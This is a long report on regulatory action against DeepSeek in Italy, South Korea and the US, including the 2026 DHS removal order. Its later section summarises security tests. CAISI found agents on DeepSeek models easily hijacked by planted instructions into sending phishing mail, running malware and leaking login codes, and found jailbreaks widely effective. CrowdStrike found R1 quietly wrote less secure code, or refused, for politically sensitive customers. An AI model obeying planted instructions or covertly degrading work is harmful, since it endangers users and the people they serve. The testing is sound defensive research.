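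The case had nothing to do with China's access to data, since any chatbot can mislead people who do not know that it can generate false information. The AGCM obtained similar commitments from Mistral, a French company, and from Nova AI, which a Turkish company operates. A permanent warning is an inexpensive but rather weak remedy.

In April 2026 the AGCM announced that the companies had added permanent warnings in Italian below the chat windows on their websites and apps. DeepSeek's warning helps Italians only if they can still use the chatbot, but more than a year earlier the Garante had ordered DeepSeek to stop processing their data. DeepSeek had told the Garante in January 2025 that it had no plans to enter the Italian market, but that December it committed to warning its Italian users in Italian.

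### South Korea's suspension

DeepSeek launched its service in South Korea on 15 January 2025 with a privacy policy in Chinese and English but not Korean. On 31 January the country's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) emailed DeepSeek questions because the company had no local representative. A PIPC official said DeepSeek "acknowledged it had insufficiently considered Korea's data protection laws", according to ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent*.

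On 15 February DeepSeek followed the regulator's advice and took its app out of South Korean stores. This stopped new downloads, but people who already had the app could keep using it. The PIPC used the pause to examine how the service worked and published its findings on 24 April.

South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' personal data to several companies in China and the United States without getting their consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. CADE's *Privacy violations* put the number at three or more companies in China and one in the United States. One of the Chinese companies was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Volcano received the full text of users' prompts, as well as information about their devices and networks.

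DeepSeek admitted sending the prompts. It said that Volcano was a separate legal entity from ByteDance, and that it used Volcano's services to improve security and the app's design. The PIPC replied that these purposes did not require whole prompts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts on 10 April.

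These findings are better evidence about DeepSeek's practices than most of what European regulators published, because the PIPC inspected the service and DeepSeek confirmed the central fact. They show that DeepSeek passed the contents of users' private conversations to another company without telling them, but not that ByteDance's staff or the Chinese government read anyone's prompts. If DeepSeek also passed on German users' prompts without telling them, that would support Kamp's complaint about Chinese data processors.

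Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reported a PIPC estimate that DeepSeek might have improperly sent around 1.5 million users' information abroad. The estimate looks too high. The service had about 50,000 daily users in its first month, and 50,000 times 30 days is 1.5 million, so the estimate probably counts many people repeatedly.

The inspection also addressed a statement in DeepSeek's policy that it collected users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms", which could in principle help identify people by the way they type. DeepSeek told the PIPC that it had written this passage before deciding what data to collect and had never collected such data. It then revised the policy.

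By the time the PIPC published its findings, DeepSeek had made most of the changes the regulator wanted. From 17 March, users could stop DeepSeek from training on their prompts, and on 28 March the company submitted a privacy policy in Korean. It had also fixed some security weaknesses and added an age check, because its terms excluded children under 14 but nothing had stopped them from signing up. The PIPC told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano and to establish a proper legal basis for sending data abroad. DeepSeek agreed, and its app returned to the stores on 28 April, a little over ten weeks after it had left.

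The PIPC's recommendations became binding once DeepSeek accepted them, and the company had to report on its compliance within 60 days. The PIPC also planned to inspect the service at least twice a year.

### Why South Korea got further

Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek took the PIPC more seriously because of the regulator's enforcement record. In July 2024 the PIPC had fined the Chinese shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won for sending customers' details to foreign sellers without telling them. In a case against the payments company Kakao Pay, it ordered the deletion of an AI model because data had been unlawfully transferred to China, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*.

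This probably helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The GDPR also allows large fines, and the PIPC would have found it about as hard as Kamp to collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou or make it delete a model there. Christakis and Raj also mention that South Korea tightened its rules on foreign companies' local representatives in April 2025, but DeepSeek had already appointed its representative in February.

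South Korea may have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than any single European country, but the evidence is thin. The service had only about 50,000 daily users there when it suspended downloads, and Microsoft's figures a year later still showed low use.

The regulators' demands differed at least as much as their powers. DeepSeek could satisfy the PIPC without moving its servers out of China, by translating a document, adding a setting and an age check, and cutting off a contractor. Greece's order was even simpler, and DeepSeek obeyed it within a week. Kamp wanted DeepSeek to stop sending data to China or to prove that the data was as safe there as in the EU. To comply without leaving the German app stores, DeepSeek would have had to run its chatbot outside China or offer guarantees about the Chinese authorities that a private company cannot make.

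This explanation fits Italy less well. DeepSeek could resolve most of the Garante's objections, and it resolved several within months. But it had begun by telling the Garante that European law did not apply to it, which left the regulator with little to negotiate about. In South Korea, it soon conceded that it had neglected the local rules. Haste may partly explain the difference, since DeepSeek had fewer than 200 employees at the time and regulators in a dozen countries were writing to it at once.

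The agreement in Seoul gave South Koreans a privacy policy they could read, some control over the use of their data in training, and a regulator that checks on the service. Even with the app back, what they type can still end up on the same servers that Kamp objected to, because DeepSeek stores users' data in China, according to its worldwide privacy policy.

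## The United States, from agency bans to a federal removal order

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, and no national regulator like South Korea's PIPC that could press DeepSeek to change how it handles people's data. American officials have mostly kept the company's products off government computers instead. They began with emails to staff in January 2025, and eighteen months later the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed a removal order covering the entire civilian federal government.

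### The first agency bans

On 24 January 2025, four days after DeepSeek released R1, the Navy emailed staff telling them not to use it for work or in private. A spokesperson later said the email referred to the Navy's existing policy on generative AI. The email therefore mostly restated a rule on all public AI tools, although its advice about private use went further than most later American bans.

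The Defense Department began blocking DeepSeek's website later that month, after some employees had already used the chatbot on work computers. On 31 January NASA's chief AI officer told staff not to use DeepSeek with the agency's data or on its devices and networks, because DeepSeek's servers were outside the United States. By mid-March, bureaus of the Commerce Department had told their staff not to download or open any DeepSeek app or website on government equipment.

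Each of these notices covered a single agency, so one official could lose access to DeepSeek while another with a similar job at a different agency kept it. The notices also dealt with what employees typed into DeepSeek's own app and website, so an agency that bought a writing tool from an American company had no particular reason to ask whether the tool sent its text on to China.

### Virginia's order and the other states

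State governors acted just as quickly. Texas banned DeepSeek on 31 January, along with several other Chinese apps, including the social network RedNote. New York restricted it on 10 February and Virginia the next day. Oklahoma and Alabama were among the states that followed in March.

Virginia's order, for example, bars state employees from downloading or using DeepSeek on state-issued devices, and contractors from doing so on equipment the state owns or leases. It also bars everyone from using DeepSeek on the state's wireless networks (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025). The order gave people who already had the app one day, until 12 February, to delete it (Governor of Virginia, *EO 46*, 2025).

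Under the order, a consultant working for Virginia's transport department may not open DeepSeek on a laptop borrowed from the department or on a private phone connected to the office Wi-Fi. The order does not apply when the private phone uses mobile data.

The order covers the DeepSeek app and "any other application developed by DeepSeek". A program that an American company writes and connects to DeepSeek's API also sends text to DeepSeek, but the order does not seem to cover it because DeepSeek did not develop it.

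The governor banned DeepSeek partly because the Chinese government might gain access to users' data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*. The order also cited studies that found unencrypted data transmission, a failure to block harmful prompts, and vulnerability to "jailbreaking", in which users trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Access to data and poor encryption are good reasons to keep an app away from state records. Jailbreaking is a weaker reason, because someone seeking dangerous instructions can use the chatbot on a personal device.

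Legislators led the effort in Georgia and Kansas. Georgia's SB 104 and Kansas's HB 2313 would ban DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models from state devices, so officials would not need a new ban for each new product. The Kansas bill became law in April 2025.

### What Congress proposed and what it passed

In February 2025, Jacky Rosen, a Democrat from Nevada, introduced S. 765 in the US Senate with Republican support. The bill would have given the White House's Office of Management and Budget 60 days to write standards requiring federal agencies to remove DeepSeek, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The office would have had to consult the officials responsible for procurement, cybersecurity, intelligence and defence.

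The bill's definition of DeepSeek covered the DeepSeek app and any successor app or service from High-Flyer or a company that High-Flyer owns. DeepSeek now has outside investors and no longer clearly counts as a company that High-Flyer owns, so a lawyer could argue that the definition does not cover a renamed chatbot.

In January 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, proposed far wider restrictions in the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China and exports of American AI technology to China. It would also have stopped Americans from investing in Chinese AI or doing AI research with Chinese organisations.

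Hawley's bill did not distinguish between officials and the public. Violators would have faced the penalties in export-control law, which include up to 20 years in prison. Press reports warned that Americans could risk prison by downloading DeepSeek, but it was unclear whether installing a phone app would count as importing technology. Downloading the open weights comes much closer to importing it, because it gives the user a working copy of the model.

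Neither bill became law, but in December 2025 Congress passed a narrower ban as part of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which it attached to that year's National Defense Authorization Act. President Trump signed the package on 18 December.

The intelligence provision works much like S. 765, but the director of national intelligence writes the removal standards. According to AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the provision bans the DeepSeek app and its successors from intelligence agencies' "national security systems", which are broadly those that handle classified information or serve military and intelligence purposes. The ban also covers systems that contractors run for the agencies. Agencies may still use the app for national security purposes and research if they take steps to reduce the risk.

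A separate section of the defence act requires the Pentagon to exclude and remove AI developed by DeepSeek. This wording is broad enough to include the open weights as well as the app. After December 2025, federal law covered the military and intelligence agencies, but civilian agencies still relied on their own notices.

### How the 2018 supply-chain act works

DHS did not need a new law to cover the civilian agencies, because Congress had passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act in 2018. The act grew out of a dispute over Kaspersky, the Russian security company. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* recounts that DHS told agencies in 2017 to stop using the company's products, and that Congress then created a standing procedure for such cases.

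The procedure starts with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a committee of officials from several agencies. Anyone inside or outside the government can refer a product or supplier to the council. The council reviews public and non-public information and can then recommend exclusion or removal, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

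The council cannot ban anything itself. It sends its recommendation to three officials, and each decides for a different part of the government.

| Official | Systems the official can cover | Restriction on DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Homeland Security | Civilian agencies' ordinary systems | DHS order of July 2026 |
| Secretary of Defense | The Defense Department's systems, and national security systems elsewhere | Defence act of December 2025, for the Defense Department |
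| Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence agencies' systems, and all systems for "sensitive compartmented information", the most tightly held intelligence | Intelligence provision of December 2025, for intelligence agencies' national security systems |

On paper, this leaves a gap for classified systems at civilian agencies outside the intelligence community. The defence secretary could close it with an order, and may have issued one without publishing it. Classified networks are generally cut off from the public internet, so the gap hardly matters for the app, but it could matter for the open weights, which someone could copy onto such a network.

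For more than six years, nobody used the act's power to exclude a supplier. The director of national intelligence issued the first order against Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software. It took effect on 11 July 2025 and became public that September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The act is therefore not limited to Chinese companies, although a Chinese company was an obvious candidate for an order.

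### What the order requires

Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on 24 July 2026. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) reported that DHS filed a public notice of the order on 19 October. The Federal Register published the notice the next day as document 2026-21447, with the order in an appendix.

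The order applies to federal civilian agencies, such as the Treasury, the State Department and the Justice Department, but not to their national security systems or systems for compartmented intelligence. It covers DeepSeek and its affiliates, and its removal requirement also covers certain products from other companies.

Agencies had to stop buying from DeepSeek as soon as Mullin issued the order. Bot Mutiny reported that the ban covers agencies' approved product lists and the online markets where staff buy supplies, so staff cannot get around it with small purchases. Agencies also had to remove any DeepSeek products they already had "immediately" or seek an exception.

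DHS gave agencies more time to remove Acronis's products than DeepSeek's. On 31 July, a week after the DeepSeek order, it signed a similar order that gave civilian agencies 180 days to remove Acronis's products. In *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies* (2026), the law firm Wiley notes that these tools have deep access to the systems they protect. An agency can delete a chatbot quickly, but it could lose data if it deletes its backup software before it has a replacement.

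But the DeepSeek order also covers other companies' programs, and removing one of those may be as much work as replacing Acronis. An agency might have to find the DeepSeek component, buy a substitute and retrain staff. The requirement to remove DeepSeek "immediately" is much more practical for the app than for these products.

Until they finish, DHS encourages but does not require agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, keep better logs, add controls against data leaks and flag unusual activity. These measures would probably catch an employee who opens DeepSeek's website. They would be much less likely to catch a contractor's program that sends an agency's text to DeepSeek through the contractor's own server in Ohio, because the agency's logs would show only the connection to that server.

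### Exceptions and the 60-day window

An agency that wanted to keep a product had to ask in writing within 60 days of the order's issuance and give a "compelling justification". It could argue that removal would harm a critical function or that the national interest required an exception, and it had to propose other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides these requests.

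Research is the most obvious case for an exception. A Commerce Department centre that tests AI models for the government has evaluated DeepSeek's models, which requires running them. The intelligence provision of December 2025 allows for research, but a civilian agency apparently has to ask CISA for an exception.

Counted from 24 July, the 60 days ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public learned of the order. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how to count them. Wiley's lawyers count the matching deadline in the Acronis order from its signing, which means it had also passed before publication. The natural reading of the DeepSeek deadline is the same.

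This was more unfair to agencies' suppliers than to the agencies themselves, which did not need the Federal Register to learn of an order addressed to them. A company whose product contained DeepSeek's model could not urge an agency to seek an exception from an order the company did not know about.

### The risks DHS cites

DHS bases most of its case on the app and DeepSeek's other hosted services. Its main worry is that officials' prompts could reach Chinese intelligence. It adds that DeepSeek collects personal information when people create accounts and "may also track and digitally fingerprint users". Fingerprinting recognises a device by its combination of settings.

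Besides its warning about malware in the models, DHS cites critical vulnerabilities that researchers found in the iPhone app. The order's footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a report by a House select committee and an analysis of the app by NowSecure, a mobile security company. NowSecure published its analysis in February 2025, almost a year and a half before Mullin signed the order, so it is weak evidence about the app that agencies were removing in July 2026.

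The footnotes may not contain all the evidence, because DHS acted on the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", and the council can consider secret material. Outsiders cannot tell whether there is much secret evidence or whether it is damning. As in Australia, this matters little for the app, because the known risk is reason enough to restrict it, but it matters more for the claim about malware in the models.

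The order does not rely on the accusation that DeepSeek trained its models on the outputs of American models. Three federal agencies made that accusation in a joint advisory in September, more than six weeks after Mullin signed the order.

### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The order requires agencies to remove DeepSeek's own products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The quoted phrase is the hardest part of the order to interpret, because "implementations" has no settled meaning for AI models and Bot Mutiny's detailed account of the order quotes no definition.

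Suppose an agency receives 40,000 public comments on a proposed regulation and wants software to summarise them. One company offers a program that sends each comment to DeepSeek's API. Another runs DeepSeek's open weights on its own servers in Virginia, as some American firms do. A third trained its own small model on summaries that DeepSeek generated, and has not used DeepSeek since.

The program that calls the API is covered on any sensible reading, because its maker built it around DeepSeek's service and it sends the comments to China. Public comments are not secret, but the program would send a confidential memo there too.

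The program that runs the weights in Virginia is very probably covered too. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes a DHS passage about account data on "DeepSeek-hosted instances of their models". The phrase "DeepSeek-hosted" implies that DHS knew other companies host the models as well, so it presumably meant to include those copies when it wrote "DeepSeek implementations" without specifying a host. The warning about malware in the models also supports this reading, since malware could do harm wherever the model runs.

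The company in Virginia could argue that a "DeepSeek implementation" is one that DeepSeek operates, which would exclude the company's own servers. This reading is possible, but a contractor would be unwise to risk a federal contract on it. The argument would not help an agency that downloaded the weights itself, because the weights are DeepSeek's own product, which the order covers separately. The order has no obvious equivalent to South Australia's exemption for open-source models that agencies run locally.

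The model trained on DeepSeek's summaries is the hardest case to classify. Taken literally, "developed using" includes it, because its developer used DeepSeek to make the training data. Woollacott reads the order this broadly, as covering "any technology built with the aid of the company's AI models".

The literal reading has no obvious limit. It would also cover a payroll system whose programmer once asked DeepSeek to fix a bug. No agency could find all such products, and removing them would do nothing for security.

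Under a narrower reading, a product is covered only if it contains or calls a DeepSeek model. This fits the reasons DHS gave, because the comments would not go to China and the company's own model would contain no DeepSeek code or weights in which malware could hide. ASPI's tests of the Australian model Agentaus 1 suggest that slanted answers might survive the training, but the risks DHS describes concern data and software security.

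Even the narrow reading could treat nearly identical models differently. In January 2025 DeepSeek published small models that it had made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's outputs. Those are DeepSeek products, so agencies must remove them. If an American company trained Llama in the same way, agencies might be free to keep the resulting model.

The narrow reading seems better because agencies can apply it and it matches the risks that DHS named. But the broad reading is closer to the order's text, and CISA has not publicly chosen between them, so a cautious agency will ask its suppliers about both.

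The products may be harder to find than to define. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party implementations as a major tracking challenge. A supplier may buy a component from another company without knowing which model it contains.

### What contractors have to do

Woollacott's report that the ban applies to contractors and subcontractors as well as agencies is broadly right, but most of these companies' duties come from clauses in their contracts. Under the clauses that Wiley describes, a DHS order applies automatically to civilian contracts and invitations to bid issued after the order becomes public. It applies to earlier ones only if the agency amends them.

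The important date for DeepSeek is therefore 20 October. A consulting firm that signed a Treasury contract in November 2026 has to follow the order, but one that signed in June does not have to until the Treasury amends its contract.

Contractors must also make a reasonable inquiry when a new order might affect their supply chain. If they find a banned product in what they supply to the government or use to do the work, they must report it within three business days and send further details within another ten. A newer version of the clause sets a 72-hour limit for the first report.

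Under these rules, contractors had to start looking for DeepSeek when the order became public, but by a simple count the deadline for agencies to request exceptions had already passed. An agency that learned in late October that an important program ran on DeepSeek's weights would have to remove the program at once unless CISA accepted a late request.

The clause bars contractors from providing a banned product to the government and from using one in their work on the contract, as PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains. A contractor can comply with the first rule by checking what it sells, but the second is much vaguer. Lawyers writing about the Acronis order in the National Law Review complained that contractors are "left to speculate" about what counts as prohibited use.

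An analyst who pastes a draft government report into DeepSeek is clearly using it for the contract. It is less clear whether a company breaks the rule if its personnel department uses DeepSeek to sort job applications and a person it hires later works on a federal project. Many contractors will probably find it easier to ban DeepSeek entirely than to argue about such cases. If so, the order will affect a good deal of private work that DHS did not mention.

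### Replies from Beijing and DeepSeek

Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, accused Washington of "politicizing technology and trade issues" and promised to protect Chinese companies' legitimate rights, but announced no retaliation. The accusation would be stronger if DHS had banned the public from using DeepSeek.

Bot Mutiny noted that neither the notice nor TechCrunch's report on the order included a statement from DeepSeek. The company could challenge the order, but according to Inside Government Contracts, an excluded supplier has few remedies under the rules. The main one is a petition to the federal appeals court in Washington.

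DeepSeek has poor prospects in that court. In September 2026 the court upheld the Pentagon's removal of the American AI company Anthropic from its supply chain, and based the decision on a broad reading of the 2018 act, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Judges who accepted the government's view of an American supplier would probably not be more skeptical of its view of a Chinese one.

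### Private use remains legal

Neither the DHS order nor the December 2025 law prohibits Americans from using DeepSeek privately. A Treasury official can still use it at home on a personal phone, and a company without government contracts can build its whole business on the API.

The government can hurt DeepSeek outside its own offices. Adding the company to the Commerce Department's Entity List would mainly restrict exports of American technology to it. That could make it harder for DeepSeek to get chips, but people could still open the app. When the Miami Herald carried a report on the list in 2026, the department had made no additions since October 2025, its longest pause, and would not comment on DeepSeek.

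## What tests of the app and the models found

DHS cited both flaws in DeepSeek's app and possible malware in its models as reasons for the same order, but researchers have found different problems in each. If an app leaks data, that is a good reason to keep it off officials' phones, but the leak doesn't affect a copy of the weights that an American company runs in Virginia. A model that writes insecure code can do so on any server. Most of the published tests date from 2025, and DeepSeek has since replaced the models tested.

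### The iPhone app

The iPhone app analysis that DHS cites came out on 6 February 2025, less than two weeks after the app reached the top of Apple's American chart. Researchers at NowSecure (2025) ran the app on real phones and recorded what data it sent and where.

Apple's operating system normally stops apps from sending unencrypted data over the internet. DeepSeek had switched this protection off for its whole app, and the app sent some data unencrypted when a user first opened it. Someone who could watch the connection, such as the operator of a public Wi-Fi network, could read details such as the phone's language setting and operating system, or alter them on the way.

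The traffic NowSecure published does not show that the app sent prompts unencrypted, although the company's summary lists prompts among the data at risk. The unencrypted requests went to a service that registers devices, while the addresses for chats and logins used normal web encryption. An eavesdropper in a café could probably learn that someone nearby was using DeepSeek on an iPhone, but not what they were asking.

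The researchers also found that the app encrypted some data with Triple DES, an outdated method. DeepSeek had written the key into the app, so anyone who took the app apart could find it. In the instance NowSecure traced, the encrypted data was only a user ID that the app had generated. A temporary file on the phone was more sensitive because it held a username, a password and encryption keys. A thief could recover these in some conditions, notably if the phone was unlocked.

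The app also gathered dozens of details about each device, including its name, which on many iPhones contains the owner's name. It sent some of this data to Volcengine, the ByteDance cloud service that later featured in South Korea's investigation. NowSecure's founder, Andrew Hoog, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that DeepSeek's methods were "on the edge of advanced device fingerprinting". His company acknowledged that many other apps collect data similarly.

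It is unclear whether or when DeepSeek fixed all of these weaknesses. South Korea's regulator recorded in April 2025 that the company had fixed some security weaknesses, but they may not have been the same ones. NowSecure advised organisations to remove the app, but suggested they could run DeepSeek's model themselves or use a copy hosted by a company such as Microsoft. Its findings therefore support banning the app but not the model's weights.

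### The open database

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, examined DeepSeek's public web addresses and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, which included users' chats in plain text, details of internal systems, and the secret keys that identify API customers.

A visitor could have taken full control of the database and perhaps got further into DeepSeek's systems. Wiz says it only listed what was there. According to Fortune (2025), Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January. Wiz did not establish whether anyone else had got in first.

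Leaving a database open is a common mistake, and DeepSeek corrected it quickly. But the open database exposed real conversations, which the flaws in the iPhone app probably did not. It also affected developers who paid for the API, but not people who ran the weights on their own computers, since the database held none of their data.

### Login code linked to China Mobile

Feroot, a Canadian security company, found a heavily disguised script on the login page of DeepSeek's website. The script linked to identity systems belonging to China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms company. In February 2025 the Associated Press asked two academics to check this, Serge Egelman from Berkeley and Joel Reardon from Calgary. They confirmed the links, according to the agency's report *Researchers Link DeepSeek’s Blockbuster Chatbot to Chinese Telecom Banned From Doing Business*, published in SecurityWeek.

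Neither Feroot nor the academics saw the page send anything to China Mobile, but they had tested logins from North America and could not rule out that it sent data about other users. Reardon thought the code probably became active for some people or some ways of logging in. One innocent possibility is that DeepSeek uses China Mobile to verify the phone numbers of China Mobile customers, which would explain why the North American tests did not detect any transfers.

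Feroot's discovery attracted attention because American regulators had refused in 2019 to let China Mobile operate in the United States, citing its links to the Chinese state. China Mobile has since invested in DeepSeek. The script is good evidence that the two companies had a technical connection in early 2025, but it does little to show that Americans' data was sent to China Mobile.

### No public case of spying

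NowSecure and Wiz demonstrated flaws that outsiders could have exploited. Neither they nor Feroot caught Chinese officials reading users' chats, and no public case of this seems to exist. South Korea's investigation came closest, but it traced users' prompts only as far as ByteDance's cloud company.

The US House of Representatives' select committee on China called DeepSeek a tool for spying in the title of its April 2025 report. It based that claim mainly on what the app collects, where the data goes and the connection with China Mobile. These facts show how Beijing could obtain the data, but not that it has.

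### CAISI's 2025 tests of the models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, ran the US government's main tests of DeepSeek's models. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek's models (R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1) with American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

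NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results of 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines instead of using the company's API. The results are therefore relevant to anyone who runs these models, even on an American server.

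The most worrying results concerned agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as an email account. CAISI describes "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, if an accountant uses an agent to sort the firm's invoices, a fraudster might send an invoice with a hidden instruction to forward the firm's passwords.

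Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on login details. Ticong reported that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

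American models were also vulnerable. In separate tests, CAISI found at least one attack that worked against each of 13 leading models. But a firm that gives an agent access to its email has good reason to care whether an attack succeeds one time in three or one time in 25.

CAISI also measured how often models responded to openly malicious requests. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, R1-0528 responded to 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This weakness mainly endangers people other than the user, such as the targets of fraud, and removing DeepSeek from government computers does little to protect them.

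The cost comparison contradicted DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar results across 13 benchmarks, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as the cheaper American model. DeepSeek's list prices were low, but according to Ticong that advantage disappeared once CAISI counted repeated attempts and tool use.

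### Beijing's version of events

NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did on politically sensitive questions. The rates were fairly low. Ticong put them at 5% of V3.1's answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

Other testers got much higher figures with different questions. In July 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek, about false claims that Beijing promotes. The chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time, according to *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025). Questions about such claims will naturally produce more failures than a broader set of political questions. Neither figure estimates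 how often an ordinary user gets a slanted answer.

Censorship increased across DeepSeek's early releases. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reported that V3 fully answered 52% of the study's sensitive questions in Chinese, while the original R1 fully answered 30%. R1-0528 more often gave short, evasive answers that read like statements from party representatives. In late 2025, CAISI repeated its own test with more questions and found that R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese.

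Slanted answers are a bigger problem for a student asking about Tiananmen Square than for a firm that wants help writing to a debtor. Banning DeepSeek from government computers protects few of the people most likely to see such answers.

### An independent reply to CAISI

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, used CAISI's results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford is an independent developer who publishes "uncensored" models, so he has a stake in how governments treat open weights.

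Hartford's best point is that CAISI reported no backdoor, spyware or theft of data by the models themselves. He accepts that the app and API raise a concern about data. He also objects that CAISI used some private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot reproduce, and did not test American models for American bias.

Some of his other arguments are weaker. He says CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but it included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI publishes. One American open model is still a limited basis for comparison, and results for Meta's Llama or France's Mistral would have helped show whether open models generally have weaker safeguards. He also attributes DeepSeek's poor resistance to misuse to a smaller budget for safety training. That may be true, but it doesn't reduce the harm to someone whose agent is hijacked.

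Hartford invites readers to run the weights, monitor their network connection and see that no data leaves the computer. This is a good test of whether a model contacts China by itself, but it would not show how the model behaves once its owner connects it to an email account and an attacker sends it a malicious invoice.

### What newer models show

Some of the 2025 findings are out of date. CAISI tested V4-Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek reported that V4-Pro roughly matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI attributed much of the discrepancy to DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks, which left out some on which V4-Pro did worse.

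DeepSeek's V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The 2025 finding that DeepSeek costs more applies to models the company has since replaced.

CAISI's report on V4-Pro did not cover hijacking, harmful requests or state narratives. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which used V4 for comparison, provides some evidence on hijacking and harmful requests. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, appeared to resist both better than the other Chinese open-weight models tested.

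None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, but it was still easier to hijack than closed American models when an automated system kept devising new attacks. V4 was evidently easier to hijack than GLM-5.2, the most resistant Chinese model. GLM-5.2's results show that a Chinese open-weight model can be harder to hijack than DeepSeek's were in 2025.

CAISI also warned that people who run open-weight models can remove the safeguards, no matter how well a model refuses harmful requests when they download it. Better safeguards help firms that want to keep them, but do much less to stop criminals who have a server that can run the model.

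In early December 2026, V4-Pro was still the latest DeepSeek model on NIST's list of evaluations. The list has no results for V4.1-Flash, the model DeepSeek's customers now use.

In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, also published safety evaluations of 15 models, two of them from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* noted that the institute had found high risks in Chinese models but had mostly left out which model produced which result. The institute's work suggests that concern about these risks is more than an American trade tactic, though it does not help anyone choose between DeepSeek and a competitor.

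### Worse code after political words

CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested whether politically sensitive words affected the code that R1 wrote. Its researchers ran the original weights, without the filters that DeepSeek might add to its app or API. They gave the model 50 programming tasks with 121 different descriptions of the customer, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks and should not have affected the code.

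CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't say where the code would be used. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike described this as an increase of almost 50%, which amounted to about eight more failures per hundred attempts.

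The Tibet result is fairly weak on its own. CrowdStrike sent each prompt five times, getting 250 answers for each description. With samples of that size, chance alone would produce such a gap roughly one time in thirty, and CrowdStrike tried 121 descriptions. The broader pattern is more convincing, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code.

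In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. It made a working site with a page for administrators, but without the checks needed to keep strangers out of that page. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning and then replied that it could not help. CrowdStrike had used the weights without outside filters, so the refusals must have come from the model itself.

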